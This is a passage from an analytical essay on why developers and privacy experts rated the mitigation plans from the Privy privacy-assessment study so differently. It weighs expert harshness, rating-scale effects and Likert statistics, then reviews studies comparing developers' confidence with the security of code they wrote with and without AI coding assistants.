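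There is good experimental evidence that specialists mark more strictly in their own field, though it comes from medical research. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at an American medical school that was awarding research grants. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without being told who had written them. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Because the assignment was random, the specialists can't simply have received worse proposals.

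Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws than other readers do. If privacy experts do the same, the gap would appear even if developers didn't favor their own plans, and a developer from another team would probably rate the plans higher than the experts did. But noticing real flaws isn't the same as undervaluing a plan. They also found signs that the experts closest to the subject ranked the proposals more meaningfully than larger groups of less expert evaluators did, so a specialist may give low ratings and still be the best person to say which plan is better.

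Another study of grants suggests that experts' low scores in particular deserve some trust. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) compared 16,636 evaluations of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, with the later publications and citations of the funded projects. Specialists were generally accurate when they gave poor scores. Their large errors came from giving high scores to proposals in their own field that later disappointed.

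This is the opposite of what one would expect if experts undervalued other people's plans. It is also somewhat at odds with the medical school's results, where specialists were the harsher judges, although Boudreau and colleagues had no outcomes to check those judgments against. Franzoni and colleagues could observe results only for funded projects, and used a statistical correction to allow for this. If a harsh reviewer helped to reject a good proposal, there were no results to show that the reviewer was wrong, and the same is true of rejected mitigation plans.

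### Criticism as a way to look clever

Reviewers may also be negative because negativity impresses people. For the 1983 paper *Brilliant but Cruel*, the psychologist Teresa Amabile edited *New York Times* book reviews into positive and negative versions that were otherwise equivalent. Readers rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and competent. Justin Berg describes the study in a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020).

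Amabile's earlier paper, written with Ann Glazebrook in 1982, suggests that people act on this. Participants judged others' work more negatively when experimenters had made them feel insecure about their intellect, or when they expected a higher-status audience. Berg calls the resulting temptation the "cruelty incentive": insecure people can gain standing by attacking an idea, whether or not it is good, and this takes less effort than coming up with one.

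The Privy experts had less reason to show off than a privacy specialist would in a meeting where finding flaws in a plan earns respect. They were filling in rating scales for researchers, and the practitioners were not in the room. They also mildly approved of the plans from the LLM version. Amabile's experiments show that criticism can benefit the critic and that insecurity makes people more critical, but they don't show that a panel of established experts will be too negative.

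### Creators and managers in the circus

Berg's own research supports both sides of the argument, because it found that creators overrated their own work and gatekeepers underrated other people's. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016), 339 circus professionals each watched ten videos of new acts and estimated what proportion of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see a performance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 of them created acts, 120 were managers, and 42 did both.

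Berg then checked the forecasts, which the Privy study could not do. In all, 13,248 members of the public each watched and rated one video. They could also share it online and give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

Creators overestimated how well their own acts would do, but they predicted the success of other creators' acts more accurately than managers did. Managers predicted no better than the public. Their main weakness was undervaluing the most novel acts. They also liked the acts less on average, and people who liked all the acts more tended to forecast better.

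Most of the managers had once been creators themselves, as Louise Lee (2016) reported for Stanford's business school, so the difference may come from the job. Berg argues that creators stay open to unusual ideas because they spend their time looking for new possibilities, while managers spend theirs applying criteria. Berg tested this by randomly assigning people either to think up new products or to write criteria for judging them. Those who had thought up products were more likely to pick out the best of four other ideas, which was also highly novel. In the circus study, though, the creators' advantage weakened among those whose own poor ideas had succeeded anyway.

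The study applies fairly directly to developers, since it found that people who made something expected too much of it. Its implications for the privacy experts are less clear. Like the managers, they were judging rather than creating. But the panel included privacy engineers and consultants, who probably devise protective measures in their own work. That makes them more like creators judging their peers, who were the most accurate group in the circus study.

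The managers' tendency to undervalue new acts doesn't explain much here either, because many of the Privy measures, such as access controls, were familiar. Success also means something different in the two settings, since a circus act succeeds if the audience likes it, while a privacy notice that people like can still fail to protect anyone.

### Experts' scores for risks and for mitigations

The Privy data allow one check on whether the experts were harsh in general. The same 13 people scored the practitioners' descriptions of risks and their plans for dealing with them. An expert who marks down anything a non-specialist writes should have marked down both. Lee and colleagues report these averages, on the six-point scale:

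| Experts' average rating | All reports | LLM version | Template version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 4.58 | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 3.86 | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Difference | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The experts gave practitioners credit for their risks, so uniform harshness is a poor explanation. The drop is also almost the same for both versions of the tool. If the LLM's polished example risks had caused the drop, it should have been much larger in the LLM version.

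However, the comparison is less decisive than it looks, because rating a risk as relevant can reflect pessimism about the product as well as respect for the practitioner's work. The same is true of severity, which the experts rated even higher. Someone who thinks AI products are dangerous and hard to fix would give high scores to the risks and low scores to the remedies. The ratings are therefore evidence that the experts don't generally look down on practitioners' work, but the experts may still be pessimistic about privacy.

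Missing detail could produce the same drop. An expert can immediately judge the relevance of "Managers could use the summary to monitor staff" because it fully describes a risk. "Show users sample contacts" only begins to describe a mitigation, so a short text hurts the plan's rating more than the risk's. A stricter standard for plans would also produce the drop, because a plan has to succeed to be effective, while a risk only has to be plausible to be relevant.

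The experts found the LLM-version plans well tailored to the product but were less convinced that the plans were effective. This slightly favours the stricter standard as the explanation, since the plans evidently weren't vague boilerplate. But a plan can fit a product closely and still leave out how it would work, so missing detail could still be the explanation.

### Whether missing detail is the plan's own fault

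One objection to siding with authors is that other people have to carry out the plan. An engineer who reads "show users sample contacts" may well build the random sample because it is easier, and most of the wrongly included relatives will then go unnoticed. The author's better design protects nobody if the engineer never learns of it. On this view, the expert is right to rate only the text, and the omission is a defect of the plan.

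The objection applies to some extent even to Privy. The tool turns each assessment into a report that practitioners can share with colleagues through a link, and Lee and colleagues asked participants for strategies they would want to share with their team. Participant P3 expected that a lawyer would want to read such a report too. A plan's author also may not have the missing details ready, since people often feel they understand something until they have to explain it.

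People defending the authors could reply that nobody builds a product from a plan written in 15 minutes. Lee and colleagues designed Privy's mitigation plans to start conversations, and P8 imagined using the tool in kickoff meetings, where the author could answer questions. Berg similarly writes in Reiter-Palmon and colleagues' book that the most creative final ideas often start out rather incoherent, and that insecure managers may reject them too soon. But authors can misjudge rough ideas too. In five experiments for *When silver is gold* (Berg, 2019), people ranked their own initial ideas before developing them and tended to overlook the most promising.

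The experts rated the plans only slightly higher as starting points for a product team, by an average of 0.2 points. The difference should have been much larger if their only complaint was that the plans were unfinished. It was about a third of a point for the LLM version and almost nothing for the template version, where the experts leaned towards doubting that the plans were a good place to start. Some experts may have based every answer on their overall impression of a plan, which would hide a larger difference. Taken at face value, though, the scores suggest that incompleteness explains a little of the experts' doubt about the LLM-version plans and very little of their doubt about the rest.

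The reply also depends on how the document is used. An expert in a kickoff meeting is wrong to dismiss a sketch for being a sketch. But an organisation may approve a product based on the measures written in a data protection impact assessment, so the conversation should already have taken place and the answers should be in the text.

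## The explanation that the rating method creates the gap

A developer and an expert could think equally well of a plan and still rate it differently. The two groups in the Privy study filled in different questionnaires, and Lee and colleagues reported the practitioners' answers as a percentage (78%) and the experts' as an average (3.86). If these differences account for the whole gap, the two groups held roughly the same opinion, and neither overrated or undervalued the plans.

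Much of this explanation is arithmetic, so we can estimate the size of the gap and how much of it the questionnaires could produce. The paper's text gives the average and standard deviation of the experts' ratings but not how many experts chose each answer, so the percentages for experts below are estimates. The actual counts would be more accurate.

### What each group rated

For each risk, Privy asked practitioners how far they agreed with a statement of confidence in their "mitigation strategies for addressing this risk". Lee and colleagues included the question to make people reflect on whether their plan was viable. The experts' questionnaire was instead meant to measure the quality of the reports, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone designed the two to match.

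| | Practitioners | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | They are confident in their strategies for the risk | The plan "is effective in addressing this risk" |
| Number of answers | Not stated in the paper | Six |
| Neutral answer | Not stated in the paper | None |
| When they answered | While writing the plan, on a video call with a researcher | After receiving the finished report |
| Reported result | 56 of 72 strategies rated effective (78%) | Average of 3.86, standard deviation of 1.47 |

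The template in the paper's appendix shows a closed drop-down menu beside each risk, so the choices aren't visible. Elsewhere in the session, the practitioners rated the risks on a three-point scale (high, medium and low), the product's benefits and intrusiveness on a five-point scale, and Privy's usefulness on a seven-point scale. The confidence question could plausibly have had five, six or seven choices, and one may have been neutral.

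Rating confidence in a strategy is also slightly different from rating its effectiveness. P3, who had five minutes to think of a strategy, could be confident in a visible recording notice as a sensible first measure. An expert could agree that the notice is sensible and still "slightly disagree" that it is effective against surveillance. Their ratings would then differ even though they might not disagree about anything. But the wording could also make a real gap look smaller, because practitioners who think a plan is excellent may hesitate to claim confidence in it when they know they aren't specialists.

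The two groups may not have rated the same text, either. Privy carries the plan for one risk over to the next because one measure can reduce several risks. Practitioners could also make final adjustments at the end of the session, so some practitioners may have rated an earlier, shorter plan than the one the experts read. If this difference affected the scores, it should have raised the ones the experts gave, so it is a poor explanation for why they were lower.

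The practitioners also answered with a researcher watching, and the interview guide included a request to explain how confident they were. Some may have wanted to sound positive about a session run by people from their professional networks, although having to justify an answer aloud could equally have made them careful.

### Why a percentage can't be compared with an average

To turn ratings into a percentage, an analyst chooses a cut-point, the lowest answer that counts as rating the plan effective. All answers at or above the cut-point count equally, so "slightly agree" can count as much as "strongly agree". An average reflects the strength of each answer but doesn't show how many people were on either side of the cut-point.

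The two measures are only loosely related. Each row below is an invented set of 100 ratings with almost the same average and standard deviation as the experts' real ratings.

| Set | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Slightly disagree | Slightly agree | Agree | Strongly agree | Average (SD) | Total agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 18 | 3.88 (1.46) | 84% |
| B | 7 | 12 | 20 | 25 | 21 | 15 | 3.86 (1.45) | 61% |
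| C | 3 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 3.87 (1.47) | 31% |

The experts would have been more favourable than the practitioners if they had answered as in set A, but fewer than a third of their ratings would have been favourable if they had answered as in set C. People rarely leave half the answer options unused, so set B is by far the most realistic of the three. Still, we can't conclude from an average of 3.86 alone that the experts approved of fewer plans than the practitioners did.

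### The size of the gap at two cut-points

A rough estimate is possible if the experts' opinions followed a bell curve, or normal distribution, with the reported average and standard deviation. This is an illustration and not a result of the study. Because the curve is continuous, "slightly agree" or higher corresponds to everything above 3.5, halfway between 3 and 4. "Agree" or higher corresponds to everything above 4.5. In symbols:

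share of favourable ratings = Φ((average − threshold) / standard deviation)

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. With a threshold of 3.5, the value in brackets is about 0.24 and the share is 60%, which is 18 points below the practitioners' 78%. With a threshold of 4.5, the value in brackets is about −0.44 and the share is 33%, which is 45 points below.

The paper is ambiguous about which answers the 78% includes, and this affects which expert figure is the fairer comparison. Lee and colleagues write that practitioners rated their strategies as effective for 56 risks, "with most agreeing or strongly agreeing" that the plans addressed them. If most of the 56 answers were "agree" or "strongly agree" and the rest were milder, such as "slightly agree", the fair comparison is with the experts' 60%. If all 56 were "agree" or "strongly agree", the experts' 33% is the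 better match.

On the milder reading, the gap at the higher cut-point can also be bounded. "Most" of 56 is at least 29, or 40% of the 72 plans, so the practitioners' share at "agree" or higher would be between 40% and 78%, and the gap would be between 7 and 45 points.

The size of the gap also depends on how many answers the practitioners could choose from. A five-point scale usually has only "agree" and "strongly agree" on the favourable side, so someone who mildly approves has to choose "agree". On the experts' form, the same person could choose "slightly agree". If the practitioners had five answers, comparing their 78% with the experts' 33% would exaggerate the gap, and 18 points would be a closer estimate.

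### Plans from the two versions of Privy

The same method gives separate estimates for the LLM and template plans:

| Estimated share of expert ratings | All plans | LLM version | Template version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly agree" or higher | 60% | 76% | 46% |
| "Agree" or higher | 33% | 46% | 22% |

Suppose practitioners were equally confident with both versions, so that each group rated about 78% of its plans effective. At the lower cut-point, the gap would be about 2 points for the LLM plans and 32 for the template plans. Nearly all of the overall gap would come from the template plans, and the experts would largely have agreed with the LLM users about the LLM plans.

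At the higher cut-point, the gap would be large for both versions, at 32 points for the LLM and 56 for the template. The template plans would still account for more of the gap than the LLM plans, but no longer for nearly all of it.

But equal confidence is only an assumption. If LLM users had rated 33 of their 36 plans effective and template users 23 of their 36, the total would still be 56, but the gap at the lower cut-point would be 16 points for one version and 18 for the other. Lee and colleagues presumably have the actual counts for each version, which would show whether this case or equal confidence is closer to what happened.

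### Repeated ratings by the same people

Even the 18-point estimate could be partly luck, since the study had few people and each of them gave several ratings. A standard formula converts repeated ratings into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = total ratings / (1 + (ratings per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike one person's ratings are. The paper's text doesn't give it, so the values below are assumptions. With a correlation of 0.5, the practitioners' 72 ratings are equivalent to 72 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 36 independent ones. The experts gave 156 ratings if each of the 13 rated three plans in each of four reports. With a correlation of 0.3, those are equivalent to 156 / (1 + 11 × 0.3), which is also about 36.

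With 36 effective ratings on each side, the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, is about 7 points for the practitioners' percentage, 8 for the experts', and 11 for the difference between them. The 95% interval for the 18-point gap therefore runs from roughly −3 to 39 points, so at that cut-point the data are compatible with anything from no gap to one twice as large as the estimate.

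An analyst who treated all 228 ratings as independent would get an interval of about 6 to 30 points and wrongly conclude that chance could not explain the gap. The 45-point gap is much less likely to be due to chance, with an interval of roughly 24 to 65 points under the same assumptions.

These intervals are rough. They assume that the experts' opinions followed a bell curve and that the two groups' ratings were unrelated, although both groups rated the same plans. The true intervals would be somewhat narrower if practitioners and experts tended to favour the same plans, but could be wider if the ratings depended heavily on which few plans were in the study.

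### How the answer options can move ratings

A person answering a rating question has to match their opinion to one of the options. The words that label those options are called scale anchors, and they are unrelated to anchoring bias, the pull of a first number on later judgements. Two people with the same opinion can choose different answers if one of them needs to be more certain before choosing "agree".

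A difference of about three-quarters of a step in how practitioners and experts used the scale could produce the entire 18-point gap, even if the two groups held identical opinions of the plans. If those opinions had an average of 3.86 and a standard deviation of 1.47, and the experts began to agree at 3.5, as before, the cut-point formula gives 60% favourable ratings for the experts. Practitioners would reach 78% if they began to agree at about 2.7.

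Three-quarters of a step is not a huge difference. The experts' averages for the LLM and template plans were a full step apart. A specialist who reserves "effective" for plans that nearly eliminate a risk and a developer who uses it for any real reduction could easily differ by three-quarters of a step. But the 45-point gap would require the two groups to differ by about 1.8 steps, roughly the distance from "slightly disagree" to "agree". Differences in how the groups use the same words seem much less likely to produce that on their own.

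Changing a rating scale can change people's answers. *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* (Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert, 2010) compared scales with four to seven answers, with labels either on every answer or only on the two ends. An online survey of 1,207 people using eight versions of the scale, and a smaller follow-up, found that the format strongly affected how the answers were distributed. But it is harder to find a feature of the Privy questionnaires that would push the ratings in the direction of the gap.

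The form had no midpoint, so people who felt torn had to choose a side. Weijters and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which adding a midpoint drew a disproportionate number of answers from the negative side. Some of the experts who chose "slightly disagree" may therefore have been neutral, which seems like a reason to think the form lowered their scores.

The effect on the average would be tiny, though. Suppose a fifth of the experts' ratings were really neutral, and three-quarters of those became "slightly disagree" and the rest "slightly agree". Those ratings would average 3.25 instead of 3.5, which would lower the overall average by only 0.05.

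The lack of a midpoint on the experts' form would narrow the gap in percentages. In the same example, 5 of the experts' 60 percentage points would come from neutral people who had to pick a side and picked "slightly agree", so with a midpoint the experts' favourable share would have been 55%. If the practitioners' form did have a midpoint, their 78% presumably excluded neutral answers, and the difference in forms made the gap look smaller than it was.

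Labels raise a similar difficulty for this explanation. All six answer options on the experts' form had labels, and Weijters and colleagues expected full labelling to make people agree more and choose extreme answers less. If they were right, the labels would have raised the share of favourable expert ratings. They also expected extra levels of agreement to let people qualify an opinion without switching sides. If so, the number of options could affect whether someone chooses "slightly agree" or "agree", but should have little effect on the 18-point gap, which depends only on which side they choose.

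The layout of the answer options can also affect ratings. Weijters, Millet and Cabooter, in *Extremity in horizontal and vertical Likert scale format responses*, report four survey experiments in which people generally gave more extreme answers when the options ran down the page than when they ran across it. Drop-down menus like the template's normally open as vertical lists. That layout might have moved some practitioners from "agree" to "strongly agree", but it wouldn't have turned disagreement into agreement.

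### Response styles and comparison groups

Some people lean towards certain answers whatever the question, a habit researchers call a response style. Someone with an acquiescent style tends to agree with statements, and someone with an extreme style favours the ends of the scale.

Acquiescence would have raised both groups' ratings, because both responded to favourable statements, the practitioners about confidence and the experts about the plans. It could create the gap only if practitioners were more inclined to agree than experts. That is possible, especially if practitioners were being polite to the researcher on the call. But Weijters and colleagues note that highly educated young adults usually show less of several response styles, and research scientists, engineers and privacy specialists are probably not among the people most prone to acquiescence.

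A common check is to include a reversed statement, such as "This plan leaves users exposed to the risk." Anyone who agrees with both this statement and "This plan is effective" is probably agreeing out of habit or misreading one of them. Surveys can also drop the agree/disagree format and ask people to rate effectiveness directly, from "not at all effective" to "extremely effective". In a 2010 comparison of the two formats, Willem Saris, Melanie Revilla and colleagues found that direct questions generally gave better-quality answers.

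People also rate things by comparison, often without saying what they are comparing them to. In a 2002 paper on surveys that compare cultures, Steven Heine and colleagues called this the reference-group effect. People in each country tend to judge themselves against their compatriots, so the averages for two countries can look alike even when the countries differ a lot.

Practitioners and experts probably used different standards of comparison. A developer might rate P3's recording notice highly because it is better than what most other developers would propose, while a privacy engineer might rate it low because it falls short of what a specialist would propose. Both could be right, and the gap would then reflect the difference between typical developers and typical specialists more than any disagreement about the notice.

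The experts' questionnaire may have encouraged them to compare the plans with their own work, because it asked them to rate whether they could see themselves coming up with a similar plan, as well as how effective each plan was. Each expert also read four reports, so a thin plan may have received a lower rating because it followed a good one. The practitioners rated their plans without seeing anyone else's.

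### Averages of ordered answers

Likert answers have an order but no fixed distances between them. Lee and colleagues coded the experts' answers from 1 to 6, and averaging such codes treats every step as equal. Moving from "slightly disagree" to "slightly agree" then counts as much as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", even though only the first is a change from disagreement to agreement.

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose two experts both give one plan a 4 ("slightly agree"), while one gives a second plan a 3 ("slightly disagree") and the other gives it a 6 ("strongly agree"). The second plan has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. But if "slightly agree" is much closer to "strongly agree" than to "slightly disagree", it might be better to code "slightly agree" as 5 and "slightly disagree" as 2. The first plan then averages 5 and the second 4.

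In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert". Every article they found that analysed ordered answers treated the distances between them as equal. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce differences where none exist, hide real ones, and put two groups in the wrong order. In one example with film ratings, the usual method and a method designed for ordered answers produced higher scores for different films.

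Liddell and Kruschke recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes that underlying opinions follow a bell curve and estimates the boundaries between answers from the data. The cut-point estimates for the Privy experts use a crude version of the same idea, with the boundaries fixed at 3.5 and 4.5 because there are no individual answers to estimate them from. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting such models with free software, so most research teams could use the method.

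Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison, between the LLM and template versions. They used ordinal regression, which doesn't assume equal steps between ratings, and the same panel rated plans from both versions on the same form. Their finding that experts preferred the LLM plans is therefore much less vulnerable to quirks of the scale than any comparison between experts and practitioners.

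People in workplaces often do more with such numbers than average them. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) reports interviews with professionals who carry out these assessments. One said they always multiply a risk's impact by its likelihood, each rated on a scale of 1 to 5. Another argued that risk scores don't necessarily offer meaningful precision.

Multiplying ratings requires a stronger assumption than averaging them, because it treats a likelihood of 4 as exactly twice a likelihood of 2. If a developer expects a recording notice to reduce the likelihood of misuse from 4 to 2, and the impact is 5, the risk score falls from 20 to 10 and the notice appears to halve the risk. If a privacy expert thinks the likelihood only falls to 3, the score falls to 15. Their likelihood ratings differ by one point on a five-point scale, but the developer's calculated risk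 reduction is twice the expert's.

### What the questionnaires don't explain

If the two forms made practitioners look more favourable than experts about everything, the same gap should appear in their ratings of the risks. Those also came from different forms, since practitioners chose between high, medium and low while experts used the six-point scale. The bell-curve method gives these estimates for the experts:

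| What the groups rated | Practitioners | Experts, "slightly agree" or higher | Experts, "agree" or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant | 76% ("high") | 79% | 52% |
| The risk is severe | 65% ("high") | 92% | 67% |
| The plan is effective | 78% | 60% | 33% |

At the lower cut-point, the experts were slightly more favourable than practitioners about the relevance of the risks and 18 points less favourable about the plans. At the higher cut-point, they were 24 points less favourable about relevance and 45 points less favourable about the plans. Relative to practitioners, the experts were therefore about 21 points less favourable about the plans than about relevance at both cut-points. The experts' severity figures were higher than the practitioners' at both cut-points.

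A general difference in how the two groups use rating scales can't produce this pattern, because it would affect ratings of the risks and the plans alike. But the comparison is imperfect. Rating a risk's relevance "high" may be harder or easier than declaring confidence in a plan, and the bell curve fits poorly when ratings bunch near the top of the scale, as they did for severity. Chance could also account for a good part of the 21 points. Still, the two groups seem to have differed more over the plans, or over the word "effective", than in how they filled in the forms generally.

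The two versions of Privy allow a stronger test. Suppose that practitioners judged their plans exactly as the experts did but had a lower threshold, 2.7 on the underlying scale, for agreeing that a plan was effective. Because the experts judged the LLM plans to be better, the formula predicts that LLM users would have rated about 90% of their plans effective and template users about 66%.

If both groups were close to 78%, a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the template users would have missed weaknesses that were obvious to the experts. The practitioners rated the two versions as similarly useful, which is weak evidence of this.

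Researchers could remove most of the doubt about the rating forms by asking both groups the same question and giving them a shared rubric or anchoring vignettes, which are sample plans that everyone rates. If the gap disappeared, that would show that developers and experts think alike about the plans, though both could still be wrong about whether the plans work.

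## Whether developers' confidence tracks results that can be checked

Nobody built the products in the Privy study, so we can't tell whether the practitioners or the experts judged the plans more accurately. Researchers who study secure coding can check developers' judgment by asking them whether their code is secure, then looking for known weaknesses in it. If developers are often wrong about code they have just written, their confidence in a mitigation plan deserves less trust too, although the comparison is limited because plans differ from code.

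Developers could be overconfident overall and still know which of their work is best. If the most confident developers wrote the safest code, a manager could lower everyone's ratings and still use them to decide what to review first. The ratings wouldn't help with that decision if confidence were unrelated to security. The coding studies provide clearer evidence on developers' overall level of confidence than on whether that confidence distinguishes good code from bad.

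### How researchers score the security of code

Researchers usually set a programming task with known traps, and a common one involves encrypted connections. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and a program should check that the name on the certificate matches the intended server. If the program skips this check, an attacker can present a certificate for a different server and intercept the traffic. The program still connects normally, so the developer sees nothing wrong.

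The simplest way to score the code is to count such weaknesses. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, listed the weaknesses that a careless solution to each problem could contain, and two people looked for them in every solution:

security score = 100 × (1 − weaknesses found / weaknesses possible)

One of their problems had 11 possible weaknesses, so a solution with two of them scored 82.

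Other researchers give points for protective features or sort solutions into categories. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues collected all the mistakes their participants made and ranked them by severity. They used the ranking to define "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure", and two raters then labelled each solution.

Two people can check whether a line of code is present without deciding how good the program is, so they tend to agree. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.96 for Asare and colleagues, and between 0.68 and 0.88 for Perry and colleagues, whose labels took more judgment.

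These scores are only partly outcome tests. Someone has to choose the list of weaknesses and decide how many a "secure" program may have, and the reviewers read the code but didn't try to break into the finished programs. But a missing check is a fact about the code, and security specialists know what attack it allows, while the Privy experts had no such facts to look for.

### Forty-four developers and no fully secure code

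*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of developers' beliefs with their results. It covers 44 freelance developers with at least a year's experience in the programming language Java. A security API (application programming interface) is ready-made code that developers call from their own programs for jobs such as encryption, but they can still use it incorrectly.

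Each developer did two tasks. In one, they used a Java library called JSSE to open an encrypted connection to a server. In the other, they let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox by using Google OAuth, a system that gives an application limited access to someone's account without their password. Every developer had the AI assistant GitHub Copilot for one task and no AI for the other, so 22 people did each task with Copilot and 22 without. They had two hours in total and knew that reviewers would assess the code for security.

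Mousavi and colleagues first checked whether the code worked. Everyone completed the connection task. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. Two reviewers, each with four years of security experience, then used a list of known misuses to check the code that worked or needed only minor fixes. The reviewers agreed closely (kappa = 0.97).

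No solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, nobody's code checked that the server's name matched its certificate. Thirty-seven of the 44 also used an outdated encryption protocol or didn't specify a version, and three accepted any certificate at all. On the Gmail task, every solution the reviewers analysed lacked the same three protections. One of them, PKCE, proves that the application finishing a sign-in is the one that started it.

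After each task, a survey asked the developers how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely." Mousavi and colleagues chart the answers as percentages, which convert to these numbers of people:

| Task | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, without AI | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Connection, with Copilot | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Gmail, without AI | 5 | 3 | 14 |
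| Gmail, with Copilot | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| All answers | 11 | 15 | 62 |

Developers said they had solved the task securely in 62 of 88 cases (70%), but the reviewers found no fully secure solutions. On the Gmail task without AI, 14 people said they had solved it securely, although only 10 had fully working code. At least four of the 14 therefore said this about code that did not fully work.

Mousavi and colleagues instead emphasise that developers recognised their code was insecure in 11 of 88 cases, counting only the answers "disagree" and "strongly disagree". This makes the developers look a little worse than they were, because some of the 15 neutral answers probably came from people who suspected a problem. The 70% is a better measure of overconfidence, since those developers said their code was secure.

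Copilot had no statistically significant effect on whether developers thought they had solved the task securely. They agreed that they had in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and in 31 of 44 without it. Fewer disagreed when they had Copilot (three versus eight), but more were neutral (10 versus five). If Copilot had any effect, it seems to have made some developers less sure that their code was insecure without convincing them that it was secure.

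The study is strong evidence that these developers were too confident overall. It can't show whether the more confident ones wrote safer code, because everyone's code was classed as insecure, and that label doesn't distinguish missing one check from missing three. Comparing each developer's confidence with their number of misuses would be more informative.

The 70% isn't a typical rate of error either. Mousavi and colleagues chose tasks that would expose developers to common misuses, and Moore and Healy found with quizzes that people tend to overestimate their results on hard tasks. Developers would presumably be right more often about code that is easier to get right.

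Many of the mistakes were easy to find, at least on the connection task. Mousavi and colleagues added a request to 38 saved Copilot conversations, asking it to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 problems with the protocol version, the one case of accepting any certificate, and 42% of the missing name checks. It helped much less with the Gmail task, where it never mentioned the three protections that all the solutions lacked.

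Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One, C9, asked it to review working code for security, received advice about storing credentials safely, and finished the task without following it.

### Developers who knew about security but didn't ask for it

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 study of 15 professional developers. The researchers interviewed them about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant. Participants could add a feature for updating user profiles, set up a new project, or fix a bug that mixed up different users' uploaded files. The instructions did not mention security, which instructions at work may also leave out.

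None of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first prompt to the assistant, although they had just discussed it in an interview. (One passage of the paper gives the number as 12.) Two developers found a security problem that wasn't mentioned in the task. P10 noticed that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. P12 asked the assistant whether any concerns remained, and it mentioned attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

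These results are about behaviour more than confidence, because Bappy and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the security of their finished code. A developer can be satisfied because the program does what the task asked. P6 was happy with the output for a study but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". In the interviews, most participants had rated their trust in AI output at between 4 and 7 out of 10, and P2 warned that code can "look correct but still be insecure". That general caution rarely led them to check the code they were working on.

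The Privy practitioners were less likely to forget about privacy, because the tool listed twelve privacy risks and included questions about mitigation. They were more like the freelancers, who knew that security mattered but still overrated what they had done about it.

### Earlier studies of belief and code

An older study, *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017), found a much closer match between participants' beliefs and their results. The researchers gave 20 computer science students up to a working day to build the registration page of a social network. They told half to store users' passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks.

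A website should never store passwords as plain text. It should add random characters, called a salt, to each password and then scramble the result irreversibly with a hash function. The salt makes identical passwords look different once scrambled. Naiakshina and colleagues gave up to seven points for these and related protections. They counted 6 as secure because it met industry best practice, and nobody scored 7.

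None of the ten students who had no instruction about security stored the passwords securely. But the students mostly knew how they had done:

| Student's own opinion | Number of students | Security scores out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Not secure | 13 | All 0 |
| Secure | 7 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5.5, 2, 1 |

Seventeen of the 20 were right, and one of the other three missed the threshold by half a point. The student who scored 1 had used MD5, an outdated hash function, and said it was "pretty secure" with a complicated salt.

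Most of this apparent support for self-ratings comes from students who had done nothing to protect the passwords and knew it. Some realised this only when the closing questionnaire asked about password storage. One said, "I felt that I missed this point." Seven students thought they had succeeded, and four of them were right. These seven are the closest comparison to the Privy practitioners, who had all tried to reduce their risks, but seven people are too few to give a reliable rate.

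Whether a developer's confidence counts as mistaken also depends on how strict a standard researchers set. If Naiakshina and colleagues had required all seven points, every student who claimed their code was secure would have been wrong. Mousavi and colleagues were similarly strict, counting any misuse as a failure. Some of their participants may have meant only that their code was reasonably safe, and some of them would have been right under a more lenient standard.

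Perry and colleagues later studied whether AI assistants make developers overconfident. They gave 33 people an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and had 14 others work without one. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. The tasks included encrypting text, adding a record to a database, and keeping a program from opening files outside a permitted folder. People with the assistant gave insecure answers more often on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

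Asare and colleagues got a more mixed result from 25 participants, nearly all of them students, who solved one problem with Copilot and one without. On the harder problem, the median security score was 54 with Copilot and 42 without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.36). Participants without Copilot were also less confident on that problem, so confidence and security rose together to some extent. On the easier problem, participants' ratings of their code's security were not clearly related to their scores.

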